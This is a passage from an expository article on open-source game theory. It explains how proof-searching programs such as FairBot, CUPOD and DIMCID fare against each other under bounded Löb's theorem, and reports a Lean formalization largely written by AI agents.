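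Duclaux and colleagues give both programs the same budget. If FairBot instead has budget m and CUPOD has budget n, the transpose of their match is CUPOD(m) against FairBot_n, with the budgets swapped. Unless m equals n, this is a different match, so the theorem no longer implies that the two searches in a single match have the same result.

The outcome does change if the budgets are far enough apart. Suppose that m is large and has more than n binary digits.

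1. CUPOD(n) looks for a proof that FairBot_m defects. That sentence contains m written out, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. CUPOD(n) finds nothing and cooperates.
2. S can prove that this search fails by measuring the sentence. The proof needs far fewer than m symbols, so FairBot_m finds it.
3. FairBot_m therefore cooperates, and both programs get 2.

Transposing this match gives the result when CUPOD has the much larger budget. CUPOD proves that FairBot defects, and both defect.

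| Budgets | FairBot, CUPOD | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot's is far larger | C, C | 2, 2 |
| Equal | D, C | 3, −1 |
| CUPOD's is far larger | D, D | 0, 0 |

The gap does not have to be exponential. If CUPOD(n) succeeded, it would have a proof of at most n symbols that FairBot_m's search fails. This would yield a proof of consistency up to almost length m in slightly more than n symbols. When m is a high enough power of n, the reasoning behind Friedman's lower bound turns such a proof into a contradiction of length polynomial in n. Pudlák's upper bound gives a polynomial-length proof that no contradiction of that length exists. FairBot_m can combine these two arguments to prove that CUPOD(n)'s search fails, if the combined proof fits within m symbols.

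These bounds are too loose to cover budgets that are close but unequal, such as k and k + 1. FairBot switches from defecting to cooperating somewhere between equal budgets and a polynomial gap, but neither argument shows where. FairBot earns a point less with the far larger budget than with an equal one, because it finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates and so cooperates in return.

### DIMCID and the other open problems

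Two more of the 2022 problems each pair a program that searches for a proof of cooperation with one that searches for a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues considered the two problems similar, but they turned out quite differently.

Open Problem 6 is to determine how FairBot_k and DIMCID(k) act against each other, where DIMCID(k) is the program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Once k is large enough, DIMCID(k) defects against every program, so FairBot_k finds no proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates, and both defect. The mistaken claim that DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot comes from an example that the 2022 paper marks as "easy".

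CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it finds a proof, it cooperates, so by soundness its opponent must cooperate too. It therefore avoids this problem with spurious proofs.

Transposing DIMCID(k) gives a program that cooperates if it proves "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. For large k, it cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot, though a designer might have intended it to cooperate only with programs it could otherwise exploit.

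Open Problem 5, CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), remains unsolved because its outcome depends on failure certificates. Transposition doesn't settle it, because the two programs are not transposes of each other. CIMCIC(k)'s transpose is DIMDID(k), which defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. By the theorem, solving Problem 5 would also solve FairBot_k against DIMDID(k), another of the nine undetermined matches, and vice versa.

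DIMDID(k), however, is the transpose of CIMCIC(k), so the two must take opposite actions when they play each other. Since CIMCIC(k) is unexploitable, CIMCIC(k) defects and DIMDID(k) cooperates at every k.

| Problem from 2022 | Status after the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| 3: FairBot_k against CUPOD(k) | (D, C) for every k |
| 5: CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k) | Depends on whether failure certificates fit |
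| 6: FairBot_k against DIMCID(k) | (D, D) for all large k |
| 9: a PrudentBot with a budget | Exists, but some of its matches depend on certificates |

Open Problem 10 concerns a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. The problem is to find a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, defects if it can't but can prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. The second search matters only if the first fails, so a proof of mutual defection must take that failure into account. Critch and colleagues could not see how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem there.

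### The proofs in Lean

The Lean formalization by Duclaux and colleagues covers the transposition theorems and the bounded version of Löb's theorem. It contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and took roughly two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

| Part of the formalization | Lines |
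|---|---|
| The system S, the programs, and Löb's theorem assuming a bound on checking costs | 23,000 |
| Proof of that bound | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of the matches | 20,000 |
| Programs with only partial information about their opponents | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every inference. The formalization adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones and contains no "sorry", which marks a missing proof. The transposition argument is one of the less demanding parts because it does not need the bound on the computational resources needed for checking.

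Each outcome theorem must be stated as holding either at every budget or only at all sufficiently large budgets. The theorem about FairBot_k and CUPOD(k) holds at every budget.

A reader who wants to trust the results still has to check that the definitions mean what they should. The results depend on an existing library of mathematical logic and ten definitions, which include the action axiom, the length of a proof and the naming of programs. In 2022, Critch and colleagues allowed any proof system that met certain efficiency conditions. The 2026 theorem answers their question for S, which Duclaux and colleagues built to be symmetric between the two actions. A system that met the 2022 conditions but gave "cooperate" a longer name than "defect" would need a separate proof.
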